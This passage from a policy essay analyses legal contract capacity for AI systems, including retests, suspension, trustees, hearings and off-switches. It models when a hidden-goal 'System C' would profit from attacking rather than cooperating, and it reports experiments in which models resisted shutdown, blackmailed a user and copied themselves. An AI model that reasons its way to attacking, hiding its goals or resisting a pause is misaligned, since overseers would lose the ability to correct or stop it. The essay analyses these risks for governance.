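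This creates a problem for retests. Harmless systems still do better by cooperating if an examiner wrongly fails 5 per cent of them. But if the examiner catches 60 per cent of systems with unintended goals at each retest, System C can expect only 6.2 from cooperating, even if it never breaks a contract. A good test for unintended goals gives System C a reason to attack before the next retest. A retest of conduct, such as whether the system has paid its debts and left its logs alone, would not have this effect, but a system that patiently hid its goals would pass it.

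A licence with a fixed expiry date also becomes too short as it runs. A three-round licence is long enough at the start, but after the first round only two rounds remain, worth 8. The regulator could instead extend the licence by one round after each satisfactory round, so that a system in good standing always has three rounds left.

Suspending a system's contract capacity without switching the system off removes its reason to cooperate but leaves its ability to attack. If a regulator believes a system is dangerous, it would be safer to pause the system first and settle its legal status afterwards. A system that has only failed a bargaining test can keep working under its operator's authority.

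### Making suspension easier to accept

One remedy is to honour contracts that the system made before its suspension. This matters most when the system has already done its part. Suppose System C sells its developer a report on a flaw in its training, in return for 1,000 hours of computing time due in March. In February a regulator reads the report and suspends System C because of the flaw. If the suspension cancelled the debt, System C would lose its payment for having been honest, and the developer would have a reason to call the regulator as soon as it had the report. A system that foresaw this would not sell such a report.

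Contracts that the system has not finished performing are more difficult. A paused system cannot manage servers, so its customer should not have to pay for the rest of the year. The statute could require payment for work already done and release both sides from the rest of the contract without damages. The customer would lose little, but the system would lose the future trade that gave it a reason to remain peaceful.

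The other party can also honour a contract without delivering computing time to a system just judged dangerous. An independent trustee could receive the payment, settle the system's debts, and hold the rest until the regulator lifted the suspension. If the regulator made the withdrawal permanent, the trustee could spend the money on a harmless purpose that the system had named when it signed the contract. Neither the developer nor the sponsor should be the trustee, because each might gain if the withdrawal became permanent.

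In the three-round example, a system that saves its earnings and loses them on suspension gets nothing from two rounds of cooperation. A trustee would preserve the 8 it earned, but an attack would still be worth more, so the system also needs some prospect of getting its capacity back. An even chance of one more round adds 2, which makes cooperation worth as much as an attack, so any better chance is enough. If reinstatement would bring five more rounds, any chance above 10 per cent is enough.

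Stated grounds and a fair hearing could improve that chance and would also make a mistaken suspension less likely. Alexander and Simon set out a procedure for systems that the law recognises as natural persons, and a statute on contract capacity could borrow much of it. Each system would name an agent in advance, and the government would keep a list of the agents. The agent would speak for the system at the hearing, since the system would be paused. Officials would review the case regularly and would have to justify each extension of the suspension, perhaps by showing that no new alignment method could solve the problem.

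American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone by weighing that person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest. If System B failed a bargaining test, there would be no urgency, so the hearing could come before the suspension. If System C were caught copying itself to an outside server, the regulator should pause it at once and hold the hearing within days, much as health authorities can isolate a patient first and hear objections later.

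A penalty can also be less than full withdrawal of capacity. Salib and Goldstein suggest barring a system from certain transactions, as the law bars dishonest lawyers from practising, and reserving small penalties for small breaches. A system that misreported one purchase could lose the right to rent servers for a month but keep its other contracts, so it would have more to lose from another breach than if it had lost all capacity.

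### Whether rights would prevent shutdown

Bengio, the Turing Award winner who proposed Scientist AI, opposes rights for AI systems because people may need to turn them off. In Futurism's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation*, he says that rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". He compares advanced AI to an alien species with bad intentions, which people would fight rather than offer citizenship. The article links his warning to experiments in which models ignored instructions to turn off, blackmailed a user who threatened to replace them, or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. It adds that this behaviour may come from patterns in the training data rather than an animal-like drive to survive. Campaigners were still making the objection in December 2026, when the Future of Life Institute released a podcast episode called *Give AI Rights,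 Lose Control Forever*.

Bengio's objection assumes that rights for AI would include a right to keep running. Natural personhood probably would include that right, but contract capacity need not. Alexander and Simon point out that the state can dissolve any corporate person it has created, so a system with that kind of status already has an off-switch. But that power also makes the status less valuable to the system, and a legislature that relied on it to reassure Bengio would have to accept the damage to its credibility.

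Contract capacity could still make shutdown more expensive. A developer that promised to run System C until December and switched it off in June would have broken a contract. A statute could provide that no contract can delay an emergency pause, and that the developer owes money for the broken promise but never has to switch the system back on. It should also keep a shutdown from cancelling the developer's debts to the system, or the developer could escape them by switching the system off.

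Alexander and Simon consider the harder case of systems that are natural persons, and assume that these would have a fundamental right to continued existence. They distinguish a kill-switch, which destroys a system, from an off-switch, which pauses it and preserves its weights and current state. A pause restricts the system's liberty but does not end its existence. Human rights law already allows such restrictions under fair procedures, as in quarantine, pre-trial detention and involuntary commitment. Governments must generally choose the least restrictive measure that will protect the public, and a reversible pause will usually be enough. They note that Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

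They also argue that rights could make the off-switch easier to use. A system that expects deletion has good reason to resist, while one with a credible guarantee of storage, review and a time limit may prefer being paused to fighting back. The off-switch in turn makes an attack less attractive. In the three-round example, a switch that stopped half of all attacks and left the attacker with nothing in those cases would cut the expected value of an attack from 10 to 5. Two rounds of trade would then be worth more than an attack, as they would with any switch that worked more than one time in five.

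Their reply rests on several assumptions of its own:

- **Control of the copies:** officials can find and pause every running copy, including any that the system has hidden.
- **Survival through a pause:** the system regards its stored weights and state as itself, and trusts people to restart it.
- **Detection:** a trusted monitoring AI can recognise danger early, and the systems it watches will report their own dangerous tendencies.
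- **Willingness to pay:** people will fund the storage and the reviews for as long as a system stays paused.

Alexander and Simon concede that some of the technology may prove impossible, and that pausing systems because of predicted danger may be the most controversial part of their plan. The plan is least reliable for System C, because a schemer would not report itself. Future of Citizenship's *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose*, an earlier reply to Bengio, goes further and admits that no law could do much to stop powerful robots that had decided to kill people. But a law that denies them rights could not do much either, and Bengio's position also depends on people being able to work the switch.

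Bengio also expects people to treat AI systems as conscious because talking to them feels like talking to someone, and to make bad decisions as a result. A right to buy electricity could then lead to demands for much broader rights. Schirmer's approach requires a separate justification for each new right, which gives lawmakers a principled reason to refuse these demands, but it cannot stop voters from finding the justifications persuasive.

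### Undoing an early grant

Salib and Goldstein rely on politics rather than procedure to reverse a grant of rights to AI systems that turns out badly. They expect the public to unite after a failed AI uprising, and doubt that legal rights would then stand in the way. They observe that after human violence, people usually struggle to remember that the accused has rights at all. They think overriding AI systems' rights would matter less morally, because people granted those rights only for human safety.

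Relying on withdrawal assumes that people will notice a danger and survive it, and that they can still manage without the systems they want to remove. If AI systems were running hospitals' supply chains, for example, a government might suspend them all and have to restore many within days, even if everyone agreed about the danger. Limits on the value and duration of contracts would slow the growth of this dependence. If the whole scheme also expired every few years unless the legislature renewed it, ending it would not require agreement on a repeal, although voters who profited from trade with AI systems would probably support renewal.

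A collective withdrawal would also take capacity away from systems that had done nothing wrong. Under Alexander and Simon's procedure, each system would get its own hearing, and System D could point to its record. In the emergency that Salib and Goldstein imagine, nobody would wait for thousands of hearings, and System D's record would look much like that of a schemer that had not yet acted. An AI system that understood this would value its rights less the more likely it thought such an emergency was, including one caused by another system.
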